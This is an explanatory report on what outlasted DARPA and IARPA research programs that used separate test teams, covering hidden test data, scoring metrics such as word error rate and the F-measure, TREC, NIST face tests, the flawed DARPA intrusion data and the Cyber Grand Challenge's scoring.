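# What outlasted government AI research programs that had separate test teams

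## What is a separate test team, and when has a method outlived its program?

The United States government funds much of its riskier AI research through two agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) works for the military, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) works for the intelligence services. Both hire universities and companies for a few years at a time to work on a defined problem, and often hire someone else to test what those teams build. When the funding ends, the builders and testers move on to other work. Researchers still use some of their datasets, software and scoring methods many years later, but others no longer run on any current machine.

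### How a program runs

Each program has a program manager. At IARPA the manager sets the goals and milestones, handles the money and develops the test criteria, according to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*. The post is temporary. DARPA managers serve at most six years, and a former manager recalls in the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) that the agency prints an expiry date on their badges.

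The manager turns an idea into a public call for proposals. A typical call is DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), for a program on AI systems that an attacker can fool with doctored images or sounds. It came out in February, and bids were due in April. It divided the work into technical areas, which are separate jobs that teams bid for. One area covered theory and defenses, and DARPA expected to pick several teams for it. The other was a testbed, a reusable environment of scenarios, data and software in which many defenses could face the same attacks. DARPA wanted a single team for the testbed. The agencies call a team that wins a bid a performer.

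GARD was planned to run for 48 months in three increasingly difficult phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Defenses would start with one camera or microphone, move on to several, and end with combinations such as video plus sound. IARPA's HIATUS program, which covered both identifying and disguising a text's author, was also designed to get harder by phase. In its call, IARPA planned for 42 months, with the texts to be attributed shrinking from more than 700 words in the first phase to 20 or 30 in the last. Teams can lose their funding along the way. In 2017 Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said the agency reviewed its contracts every six months to decide whether to keep funding them (Government Executive, *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, 2017).

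The GARD program's schedule ends at month 48 with "Final Delivery". DARPA asked for a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations" and wanted it ready for transition, the handover to a body that will keep using or maintaining the results. But the schedule includes no software maintenance after month 48. Similarly, the call for DARPA's explainable AI program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), encouraged teams to deliver software that others could maintain but named no one to maintain it.

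DARPA programs last three to five years on average. As of 2016, the agency's archive of finished programs carried a notice that DARPA moves its resources elsewhere when a program ends, that the staff may no longer be available to answer questions, and that the listed websites may be dead.

Promising results can lead to a follow-on program inside the same agency. *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* cites William Bonvillian and Richard Van Atta, who call these "multigenerational programs". A follow-on needs a new decision and a new budget, and it may have no use for the old test. Some programs are also getting shorter. In April 2026 IARPA (2026) released five AI programs in a new, leaner format, and the contract tracker Govly puts their length at 12 to 18 months each. The plan still includes independent testing, according to *A--DOI-ETA-FY26-30*, a summary of the call by Sweetspot,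 another tracker.

### Why pay someone else to test?

A separate test team designs or runs the tests for a program, while the performers in the same program build the systems. The agencies call the test team's job test and evaluation. Matheny told an audience in 2017 that testing took a fourth of IARPA's budget.

The plainest reason to pay for a separate test team is to avoid a conflict of interest, since a team whose next contract depends on a score should not produce that score. In the GARD program, DARPA barred any organization that won work on defenses from working on the testbed, partly "to ensure objective test and evaluation results".

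A separate test team also lets an agency compare performers. If five teams each test on their own data, their scores can't be ranked, and the agency needs a ranking to choose which teams to keep. In HIATUS, IARPA planned to pool the teams' training data at the end of the first two phases, so that a better score would reflect a better method rather than a larger dataset. The test team collected data that no single performer would have gathered, and its results were meant to help the performers find their mistakes.

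Several kinds of organization do this work:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, heads the list of testing partners that IARPA (2024) gives for TrojAI, its program on hidden backdoors in AI models.
- The armed services have research laboratories of their own.
- Some universities run laboratories with long-term government ties, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins.
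- MITRE, a nonprofit company, operates research centers that the federal government funds.
- Ordinary contractors also test. The HIATUS team was to combine government and contractor staff.

Procurement rules push some of these bodies toward testing. IARPA's *Approach to Managing Organizational Conflicts of Interest (OCI)* (2009) bars federally funded and university-affiliated research centers from competing with private bidders, because they see sensitive and proprietary material as trusted agents of the government. IARPA may still fund them for work that the private sector cannot supply. Since these centers cannot bid against the developers and already handle other firms' secrets, they are obvious candidates to examine and score every competitor's software.

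### Four questions about independence

"Independent" can mean several things, and an arrangement may be independent in one way and not in another. Four questions separate them.

In GARD and HIATUS, the agency pays both the performers and the test team. The test team has no stake in any one performer, but it works for a sponsor who may want the program to look good. The HIATUS test team takes direction from the program manager, and IARPA kept the right to revise the metrics during the program. How much this matters depends on the sponsor. Matheny thought his agency's success rate was too high, with 70% of projects passing to an intelligence agency. He wanted 50%, because he thought succeeding too easily meant the problems were too easy. A director with that view has little reason to want an easy test.

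If the builders hold the test data, everyone else has to trust that they did not train on it. The HIATUS test team collects the test documents itself and keeps most of them from the builders throughout the program.

The test team's role varies by program. HIATUS performers hand over their software in containers, which include everything a program needs to run, and the test team runs them. In GARD, one performer builds the testbed, and a government evaluator devises the scenarios and conducts the evaluations. The separation can also start late. In the explainable AI program, DARPA planned for developers to spend the first phase on test problems they chose themselves.

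**Who may publish the result?** *Structured for innovation* describes DARPA's general policy of leaving fundamental research free of publication restrictions, except for results that would expose the performance of military systems. The GARD call applied that policy to the teams it hired, including the builder of the testbed, but not to the government evaluator, because that role was not open to bids. In HIATUS, the scores go to all the teams and to interested parts of the government, but sharing them this way does not amount to publication. Outsiders who never see a score cannot check it or compare a later system with it.

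### Hidden data, and how a team can wear it out

Hidden test data, which the agencies call sequestered data, is test material that the tester keeps and the builders never see. It protects against the simplest form of cheating, memorizing the answers. But a team can still tune its system to a hidden test without seeing it, if the team can get its score often enough.

Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no items, and a team's system gets 70% of such items right in the long run. The team trains 20 versions that differ only in their random starting points, so none is really better than another. Their scores still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The team submits all 20 and reports only the best score, which will average about 78% if the versions make their mistakes independently.

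The tester then uses a holdout set, a second hidden set that is used rarely and shows whether builders have tuned their systems to the first one. The winning version scores about 70% on this set, eight points lower than on the first. With 1,000 items, its score lands within three points of 70% about 19 times in 20. The eight-point drop comes from using the same test to pick the winner and to measure it, which is a form of overfitting.

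The effect is usually smaller than this because real versions of one system tend to miss the same items. But it can be far worse if the team can see the items and submits a list of answers, because the team can then change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 submissions, it knows all 100 answers without having learned anything about the task.

Program designers can slow this down in several ways. They can collect software instead of answers, as HIATUS does. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) called for the test team to run each submitted detector on the team's own hardware. The detector had to examine every AI model separately, without carrying over anything learned from the others. Designers can also limit the number of official tests. HIATUS planned three in each phase, nine in all, plus one dry run.

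Rationing only works if research teams can practice elsewhere, and for that they need the test harness, the software that loads a system, runs the tests and records scores. The HIATUS test team writes the harness and gives it to the research teams at the start, along with some development data. They can then practice on their own as often as they like. The official test uses the same harness on documents they have not seen.

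Even careful testing uses up hidden data, because performers need to see some of their errors to fix them. IARPA therefore planned to release a small part of the test set after each evaluation. Once a document by one of the test's known authors is released, everything else by that author also leaves the hidden set. Otherwise a system could learn the person's style from the released pages and appear better than it is.

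When the program ends, the agency can publish the whole test set so that anyone can use it, but later systems may then have trained on it. If the agency keeps the set secret instead, someone has to be paid to keep storing it and running the tests.

### What can survive, and how far

Four kinds of things can outlive a program. **Data** stays usable if someone hosts it and the license allows reuse, though it can become outdated. **Software** breaks sooner, because it depends on other software that keeps changing. **Metrics and protocols**, the rules for what to measure and how, need almost no upkeep. A formula published in a paper will still work in thirty years, and people may use it without knowing where it came from. **Institutions** are the teams and offices that know how to run the test. They cost the most to keep, and a hidden test cannot continue without them.

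"Survived" is also too coarse a word, because it covers both a file on a forgotten server and a test written into a contract. The table separates five levels of survival, using an imaginary program, Inkwell, that paid teams to detect forged signatures on scanned checks and ended in 2018.

| Level of survival | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Available | People can still get a copy. | A university server offers the Inkwell scans for download. |
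| Still runnable | It works on a current machine without major repairs. | A student installs the Inkwell harness on a new laptop and reproduces a score from 2018. |
| Maintained | Someone fixes faults and keeps it up to date. | A national laboratory pays an engineer to repair the harness and add new scan formats. |
| Used for new results | People measure new systems with it. | A start-up reports the Inkwell score of a detector it built this year. |
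| Required by a rule or contract | Someone has to use it. | A bank's purchasing contract demands a passing Inkwell score. |

The levels do not always come in order. Researchers still use many datasets that nobody maintains, and a contract can require a test whose software no longer installs. Different parts of one program can also reach different levels. Inkwell's way of counting errors might remain in the bank's contract long after its code has stopped working.

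A download page is weak evidence that a method has outlived its program. It shows that someone once put a file online, and perhaps that the file is still there. Showing that the software runs, that anybody answers bug reports or that anyone has used it lately takes other evidence, such as a recent successful installation, a dated repair, a new paper with new scores or the text of a contract. A test that is still in use may also have no download page, because the laboratory running it keeps it hidden.

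Heavy use of a test is also weaker evidence of its quality than it seems. If Inkwell's staff scanned the genuine checks on one machine and the forged ones on another, a detector could score very well by recognizing the scanner, and 300 papers could report steady progress in detecting forgery without measuring it. Researchers often choose an old test so they can compare their scores with earlier ones, and a bad test allows that just as well as a good one.

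## What did the early speech, text, face and intrusion tests leave behind?

DARPA began paying outsiders to score language research in the 1980s, when it needed a way to justify funding the field. John Pierce of Bell Labs had chaired the committee behind the 1966 ALPAC report, which found little to show for years of spending on machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", that described speech research as driven by glamour and deceit. Sponsors then withdrew funding. In *Emerging trends*, Church (2017) credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by building programs around evaluation. Church doubts that any other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

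### Charles Wayne and the common task

Wayne's programs used what DARPA came to call the Common Task Method, in which every team works on the same problem with the same data and an outside body scores them all using one agreed measure. For speech, that body was NIST (known until 1988 as the National Bureau of Standards), which prepared the test recordings and scored the systems' output.

This answered Pierce's complaint, because a team can't rehearse with recordings it has never heard, as it can with sentences it picks for a demonstration because it knows they will work. The sponsor also gets a number it can compare with last year's. Wayne wrote in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991) that both programs "emphasize objective performance evaluation".

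It is harder to say how much of the later progress came from the testing. A summary of an article by Mark Liberman and Wayne, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), credits the method along with numerical targets and several years of steady funding. It also mentions larger datasets and faster computers. Wayne was also judging his own work. As evidence that the method has survived, Church points out that researchers now set up shared tasks and leaderboards without Wayne.

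### Word error rate

The usual score for speech recognition is the word error rate. A person first writes down what the speaker said to make a reference transcript. Scoring software then lines up the system's transcript with the reference and counts substitutions (S), where the system wrote the wrong word; deletions (D), where it missed a word; and insertions (I), where it added one. N is the number of words in the reference.

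Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "list the three ships that left port on Monday", which is nine words.

| Reference | list | the | three | ships | that | left | – | port | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | list | – | three | ships | that | left | the | port | on | Sunday |

The system dropped one "the", added another and got the day wrong. That makes three errors in nine words, or 33%. The error rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words.

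All errors count the same, even though the two misplaced articles would bother nobody and the wrong day could send someone to the port a day early. The score also depends on rules outside the formula, such as whether it is a mistake to write "3" where the reference has "three". In a DARPA test, NIST settled such questions once, for all the teams.

People still use word error rate to report new results. OpenAI used it when it released its Whisper speech recognizer in 2022, but wrote its own software to standardize spelling and formatting before scoring. Its results are therefore comparable only with others scored under the same rules. People can use the metric without NIST, but they need some coordination to apply it the same way.

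### Precision, recall and the F-measure

Extracting facts from text is harder to score than speech recognition, which has a single reference transcript, because a system can report too little, too much or both. DARPA funded a series of tests of this task, the Message Understanding Conferences. A Navy research center started them in 1988, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), a study that NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI International.

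The Navy center gave each team sample military messages and instructions on what information to extract from them. After building their systems, the teams received new messages shortly before the conference and had to process them without changing the systems. The organizers compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand.

They scored it with two measures from research on document search. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the answers in the key that the system found. Say the key holds 50 facts, and a system reports 40, of which 30 are correct:

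- Precision = 30 / 40 = 75%
- Recall = 30 / 50 = 60%

Either number is easy to inflate alone. A system that reports only the one fact it is surest of may have 100% precision and 2% recall. In 1992 the organizers therefore added the F-measure, which they adapted from a formula that the computer scientist Keith van Rijsbergen had published in 1979. With precision P and recall R, the usual version is

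F = 2PR / (P + R)

For the system above, F is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or about 67%. For the cautious system with one correct fact, the ordinary average of precision and recall is 51%, but F is just under 4% because the formula pulls the result toward the lower of the two.

A more general version lets the tester decide how much recall matters compared with precision:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, this is the formula above. With β = 2, recall counts for more, and the first system's score falls to 62.5% because its recall is lower than its precision. Someone has to choose β, and a team whose system has high recall will prefer a larger value than a team whose system has high precision.

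The Message Understanding Conferences ended with the seventh, in 1998, but researchers still use the F-measure for almost any task in which a system has to find some items and ignore others.

### How TREC scores a search engine

Statistical methods for searching documents already existed, but hardly anyone had enough documents to test them on. According to Rowe and colleagues, Gerard Salton of Cornell University lobbied the online search service DIALOG in the late 1980s to adopt his methods, but DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tried them on a large collection. Karen Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen had proposed a large shared collection in 1975 but never got the money to build it.

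DARPA supplied the money fifteen years later. Wayne needed a test for TIPSTER, a new DARPA program on text processing, and asked Donna Harman of NIST to make one. Her collection, finished in 1991, held about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest one in common use until then. Harman then suggested that DARPA release the collection to everyone and fund a workshop where outside groups could compete on it. The workshop, called the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), was first held in 1992.

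Wayne told RTI that another agency or a private company would probably not have seen this wider use. He was praising a tester he had picked, but the order of events supports him, because the tester had the idea of opening the test to outsiders.

A fair score needs to know which documents are relevant to each query. With 750,000 documents and 50 queries, that would take 37.5 million human judgments. TREC avoids this with pooling, which Spärck Jones had also proposed. It works like this:

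1. NIST publishes the documents and the queries, which it calls topics.
2. Each group runs its own search engine and sends NIST a ranked list of documents for every topic.
3. NIST takes the top of each list, for instance the first 100 documents, and merges them into one pool per topic.
4. Assessors read every document in the pool and mark it as relevant or not. Most of NIST's assessors are retired intelligence analysts, according to Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*.
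5. NIST counts everything outside the pool as irrelevant and scores all the lists.

If 30 lists go into the pool, the assessors read at most 3,000 documents per topic, or 150,000 for 50 topics. The real number is lower because the lists overlap. The assessors make the answer key only after the groups have submitted, so no group can have trained on it.

Assessors often disagree about which documents are relevant. Soboroff and Awad point out that this changes the scores but leaves the order of the systems much the same. A more serious worry is that pooling might be unfair to a search engine built later, because it may find relevant documents that no earlier system found, which will count as mistakes.

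In 1998, Justin Zobel tested whether TREC collections were fair to systems that had not contributed to the pool of judged documents. For each system that had contributed, he removed the relevant documents that only that system had found and scored it again. In the 1996 collection, taking part had raised a system's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. In the 1994 collection, the average was 2.2%. Researchers could therefore test new systems on the old collections and get nearly fair results, which is why a TREC collection stays useful after its conference is over.

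This stops working when the collection grows much faster than the pool. By 2005, documents of one common type could fill the whole pool, and systems that found other types got unfairly low scores. NIST has since tried several other ways to choose which documents to judge. Soboroff and Awad write that each one reduces the work but can favor the systems that took part, complicate the logistics, or both.

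Generated answers are a bigger problem for reuse. Many TREC participants now submit systems that write a text with citations instead of listing documents. Assessors check whether each cited document supports the sentence that cites it, and which required facts the text covers. The next system will write different sentences, so the old judgments won't apply to them. Soboroff and Awad say that these methods "do not create reusable test collections". NIST can still run the test each year, but the test leaves much less for others to use.

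### What the 2010 study estimated

Rowe and colleagues asked researchers what TREC had been worth to their organizations. The survey question named a price, which was raised or lowered until the respondent's answer changed. They got 404 responses and used the 93 from people who said they worked for American organizations.

These people reported a total of $105 million in benefits for 1991 to 2009, in 2009 dollars. Including an estimate for organizations that had not answered raised the total to $153 million. TREC had cost about $29 million to run, and participants had spent another $1 million on attending. After discounting at 7% a year, Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar spent had returned $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

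The report gives the running cost as $41.7 million in one place, but its yearly figures add up to $29 million, and a later paper by Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) uses about $29 million. The estimated benefits would be well above the costs even at the higher figure.

The benefits are much less certain than the costs. Respondents had to imagine two decades of research without TREC, and Rowe and colleagues admit that people who had benefited from it were more likely to answer. Companies accounted for about $90 million of the $105 million but supplied only 28 of the respondents. On average, respondents attributed 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC, but Rowe and colleagues called this figure highly subjective and left it out of the total. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told them that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its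 collections were too small.

The survey's answers about what people had done are better evidence. Seventy of the 93 researchers had published papers using TREC collections. Sixty-six had applied TREC's evaluation methods to data from elsewhere, so most found the methods useful even without TREC's documents.

### Faces that the vendors never see

TREC participants see the documents and run their own software. In NIST's face recognition tests, they do neither.

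The face recognition tests grew out of FERET, a Defense Department program that began in 1993 with support from DARPA. A face recognition system can wrongly match photographs of two different people, which is a false acceptance, or fail to match two photographs of the same person, which is a false rejection. A stricter system makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections, so testers fix one rate and compare systems on the other.

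Jackson (2007), in *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*, reports that false rejections in face recognition tests fell from 79 in 100 in 1993 to 54 in 1997 and 20 in 2002, at a setting that allows one false acceptance in a thousand. The trend is probably right, but the tests differed. The 1993 figure is for the only algorithm tested that year, the 2002 figure is an average over several, and the early tests used far fewer images.

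According to Jackson, NIST took over from DARPA in 2002 with the Face Recognition Vendor Test, which tested commercial products. He calls it the first, although NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* also lists one in 2000. For the 2006 edition, NIST used hidden test data "to guarantee an accurate assessment".

NIST later replaced the occasional tests with a permanent one. A company submits its algorithm as a compiled library, a file that NIST can run without seeing how it works. The library has to fit an interface that NIST specifies, so that the same test harness can load every company's software. In a report on searches through large databases of faces, NIST (2020) describes running the libraries on mugshots, profile views and webcam photos and publishing the accuracy next to the developer's name. The company never sees the images. Because NIST can't see the algorithm, it can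 report how often a product fails but can say little about why.

To keep companies from tuning their software to the hidden images, NIST lets each company submit only once every four months to each of its main tests, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025). At that rate, the 20 submissions in the previous section's example would take almost seven years.

### Who still runs these tests, and who pays

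TREC and the face tests were both still running in 2026, decades after the programs that started them had ended.

DARPA paid for nearly all of TREC in its first three years. NIST began contributing program money in 1994, and by 2003 DARPA's share had dropped to zero, where it stayed until 2009. From 1991 to 2009, Rowe and colleagues count $11.2 million from NIST, $5.9 million from DARPA, $1.9 million from outside government, and $10.1 million from other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the CIA. By the time DARPA stopped paying, TREC had other sponsors that wanted better search tools for themselves.

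Participation in TREC grew from 22 groups in 1992 to 121 in 2011, fell to 46 in 2023 and recovered to 73 in 2025. NIST's 2026 *Call for Participation* listed seven tracks, down from ten the year before, and a meeting in November. NIST has also merged two related series, one on video and one on language processing, back into TREC. Similar series run abroad. NTCIR, in Japan, began in 1999 and was recruiting in May 2026 for its nineteenth round (Ruiz-Dolz 2026, *NTCIR-19 2nd Call for Participation*). The European series CLEF has run since 2000 and issued a *Call for Papers* for its 2026 conference.

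NIST still organizes TREC, but it no longer promises to pay for the judging. NIST's *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) requires every proposal to include a plan for judging "that does not rely on NIST resources". NIST says it will try to support as many tracks as it can but can't predict its budget that far ahead. Volunteers coordinate the tracks. If NIST's money for assessors runs out, each track will need funding from elsewhere or will have to use AI models as judges. A new track in 2026 tests how well AI judges agree with human judges.

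The face tests have a wealthier backer, the Department of Homeland Security. NIST (2021) thanks three parts of the department for their support, including Customs and Border Protection, which checks travelers' faces. In another face recognition report, NIST thanks the department's staff for image data. An agency that uses face recognition has an obvious reason to want the testing to continue, and it has pictures that no university could collect.

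Even so, the tests stopped for a while in 2025 when NIST upgraded its computers (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*). They have since resumed. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported new results for software that checks whether two photos show the same person. The software's accuracy still differed between demographic groups. A month later, NIST began requiring newcomers to the database search test to first reach a minimum score on the two-photo test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

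### The intrusion data that lasted too well

DARPA also used a separate tester for intrusion detection, and the data stayed in use for many years even though researchers soon found serious faults in it.

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. To compare such systems, DARPA had MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, run evaluations in 1998 and 1999. Real network traffic contains people's passwords and email, so the laboratory couldn't just record and share it. Instead, the laboratory built a testbed that imitated a small government site, used artificial users to produce the normal traffic, and attacked the testbed's machines.

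*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes three weeks of training data and two weeks of test data, with more than 200 attacks of 58 types. Eight sites took part. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third training weeks contained no attacks, so that systems could learn what normal traffic looked like. Some teams also delivered their software to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which tried it on a live test network. Lippmann and colleagues reported fewer than ten false alarms a day.

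The tester was separate from the builders and made its own data, so the test looked careful. But the normal traffic in that data was artificial, and the false alarm rate depends on normal traffic.

John McHugh, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published a long critique of the intrusion tests in 2000. Lincoln Laboratory had modeled the test traffic on real Air Force networks but had published no measurements showing that the two were alike. Real networks carry many damaged and odd packets that can set off a detector when nobody is attacking. If the simulation left these out, the false alarm figures could be far too low. McHugh also questioned the mix of attacks, which the laboratory had not matched to what real sites face. He did not measure how unrealistic the traffic was.

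Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, made that comparison using real traffic from a university department's server. They found that the simulation had left traces that distinguished attacks from normal traffic. For example, every internet packet carries a counter that drops by one at each router it passes. In the simulated data, the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks, while most normal packets had 127 or 254. A detector could catch attacks by that number alone with hardly any false alarms, but it would be useless on a real network.

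Mahoney and Chan then mixed real traffic into the simulation and ran five detectors on both versions. All five found fewer attacks in the mixed data, but the reasons for the detections made more sense. Anyone with access to real traffic could repair the simulation the same way. But real traffic is private, so two laboratories that mix in their own recordings are no longer using the same test.

A simplified version of the data spread even more widely. KDD Cup 99, a data mining contest, used a table made from the 1998 traffic. Each row summarizes one network connection with 41 features and a label. Students could load the table into ordinary machine learning software without knowing much about networks.

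In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of the rows in the KDD Cup 99 training set and 75% of those in its test set were duplicates. Many attacks of the time flooded a machine with identical connections, and each connection had its own row. These duplicates distort the scores. If 800 of 1,000 test rows are copies of one flood, a detector that recognizes the flood and gets only half of the other 200 right still scores 90%.

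Tavallaee and colleagues also trained 21 classifiers on samples of the data. All 21 correctly labeled the same rows, about 86% of the test, so most of the test was no help in distinguishing good methods from mediocre ones. They released a version without the duplicates, called NSL-KDD, but its traffic was still simulated, and they acknowledged that it still had some of the problems McHugh had described.

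Researchers kept using the data anyway. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (2009), Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues noted that the 1999 set was widely used despite its known faults. With their own tool, they found that it lacked damaged packets, as McHugh had feared, and that its traffic varied wildly over time. In a 2016 review, Atilla Özgür and Hamit Erdem counted 149 journal articles that had used the KDD Cup table between 2010 and 2015, ten to fifteen years after McHugh's critique.

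Researchers kept using the DARPA intrusion data because they wanted to compare new scores with old ones, and because the data was free and labeled and raised no privacy problem. NIST kept adding material to TREC and the face tests, but nobody added to the intrusion data after DARPA's evaluations ended. Lincoln Laboratory still offers the 1999 files for download.

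## What remained of the Cyber Grand Challenge?

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016, for software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. DARPA called these programs cyber reasoning systems. In the earlier intrusion detection tests, Lincoln Laboratory had tried to imitate a real network but got the normal traffic wrong. For the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA paid for new programs written for the contest and had flaws planted in them, so the testers knew many of the flaws in advance.

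### From a hundred teams to seven

*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that more than 100 American entrants registered. DARPA funded some of the teams from the start, and the others entered at their own expense. On June 3, 2015, the teams received 131 compiled programs without source code and had 24 hours to work on them. For each program, a team's system could return a repaired version and a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the original crash. The seven best teams reached the final.

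The final took place in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, alongside the hacker convention DEF CON. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*, it used 82 programs and ran for 96 rounds of about four and a half minutes, with breaks for scoring. Each system defended its own copies of the programs and attacked its rivals' copies, but only through DARPA's computers:

1. DARPA's computers sent each program up to 1,050 ordinary requests per round to check that it still worked, and mixed the rivals' attacks in among them.
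2. Each system studied the programs and the traffic, then submitted attacks, repaired programs and network filters.
3. New attacks ran in the next round.
4. A repaired program spent the next round offline, where rivals could download it and look for weaknesses, and went live in the round after that.

An attack counted if it crashed the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, which stood for taking control of the machine. It also counted if it read four bytes from a protected page of memory, which stood for stealing a secret.

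Nobody could help a system during the final. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) describes an air gap around the computers, with every outside cable unplugged and every wireless device removed. Data could leave the area, for instance on a robot, but could not enter. Mayhem won, earning $2 million for Brumley's company ForAllSecure, which had built it.

All the programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux for the contest. A program asks its operating system for services through system calls. Linux has more than 300, and DECREE had seven: stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, get memory, give memory back, and get random numbers. DECREE had no files. Team Shellphish wrote in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of its members saw DECREE as the main thing that made the contest possible, because it let them concentrate on analyzing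 programs. Since DECREE programs don't run on ordinary computers, DARPA could also publish their flaws without endangering anyone.

### Who wrote the test, and who had to stay away

DARPA hired several groups to write the programs, including the companies Lunge Technology and Cromulence and a team from the military academy at West Point. Its instructions to them, DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, asked for small network services that did something realistic, such as transferring files, with at least one hidden flaw that an outsider could reach. For the final, the authors also had to supply:

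- a working proof for each planted flaw
- a repaired version
- a generator that could produce a million different test requests

The organizations that wrote the challenge programs could not use real network protocols or share code with each other, so studying one program would not help much with the next. DARPA then checked every submission independently.

A second group ran the computers and the scoring. It included staff of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Naval Postgraduate School, who described their work in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018). The two groups overlapped a little, since Chris Eagle of the Naval Postgraduate School helped design the scoring and wrote some of the programs.

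Both groups had to stay separate from the competitors. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) barred anyone the agency paid to support the contest from entering it. Finalists had to send DARPA a paper describing their system, and one competitor asked whether the organizers would use these papers to defeat a particular approach. DARPA promised in its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016) not to show the papers to the people writing the programs.

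DARPA also limited its own freedom to interfere. It derived the random numbers for the final from phrases supplied by all seven teams and a phrase of its own that it had fixed beforehand. Before the event, it published cryptographic fingerprints of the scoring formula and the schedule of programs, so anyone could later check that neither had changed. In HIATUS, by contrast, IARPA kept the right to revise the metrics during the program.

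### How a slow patch could cost more than a flaw

In the final, each team received a score for each program in each round:

Score = availability × security × evaluation

**Availability** runs from 0 to 1 and is the lower of two marks, one for how many test requests the program still handles correctly and one for performance. Performance depends on overhead, the extra time, memory or file size that a patch adds. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* defines the overhead for time as

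Overhead = time of the patched program / time of the reference program − 1

DARPA scored each patch on its largest overhead, after dividing the file size overhead by four, and deducted no points for overhead up to 5%. For example, if a patch added 3% to memory use, 8% to running time and 16% to file size, the file size increase would count as 4%. The patch would be scored on the 8% and lose points.

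**Security** is 2 if no rival breaks into the program in that round, and 1 if at least one does.

The **Evaluation** score is 1 + x / (N − 1), where N is the number of teams and x is the number of rivals whose copy of the program the team breaks into. With seven teams, a team that breaks into two rivals' copies scores 1 + 2/6, or about 1.33.

The table works through one program in one round. It assumes that the slow patch has an availability of 0.45.

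| What the team does | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the flaw, and nobody attacks it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaves the flaw, and a rival breaks in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs a slow patch that keeps everyone out | 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Runs a fast patch and breaks into two rivals | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Has a new patch waiting to go live | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

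So the slow patch works but scores less than leaving the flaw open. Installing it also takes the service offline for one round, which scores zero. Suppose ten rounds remain and a rival breaks in whenever the flaw is open. Leaving the flaw open earns 10 points, the slow patch earns 0 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, and a perfect patch earns 18. If nobody attacks, leaving the flaw open earns 20, two points more than even the perfect patch.

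DARPA wanted to penalize slow patches because companies don't install patches that slow their products down. But it did not tell the teams how steeply the score would fall beyond the 5% overhead it allowed without penalty. Team Shellphish found overhead so hard to measure that it gave up testing the speed of its own patches during the final. Price and colleagues later conceded that keeping the measurements vague had led some teams to model them incorrectly.

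### A system that did nothing would have come third

After the final, a security researcher used DARPA's released score files to calculate how an eighth system that did nothing would have scored. In *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), the idle system gets 258,500 points, on a scale where each score is multiplied by 100. That is more than the 254,452 points that earned Shellphish third place. Mayhem won with 270,042 after a fault left it idle for about the last 30 rounds.

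The 258,500 figure is probably somewhat too high. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the flaw, and these would have worked against an idle system. fuzyll also accepted the official scores without checking them. But the organizers' own figures support the same conclusion. Price and colleagues report that the teams broke into only 20 of the 82 programs, so patching before an attack usually lost points for no benefit.

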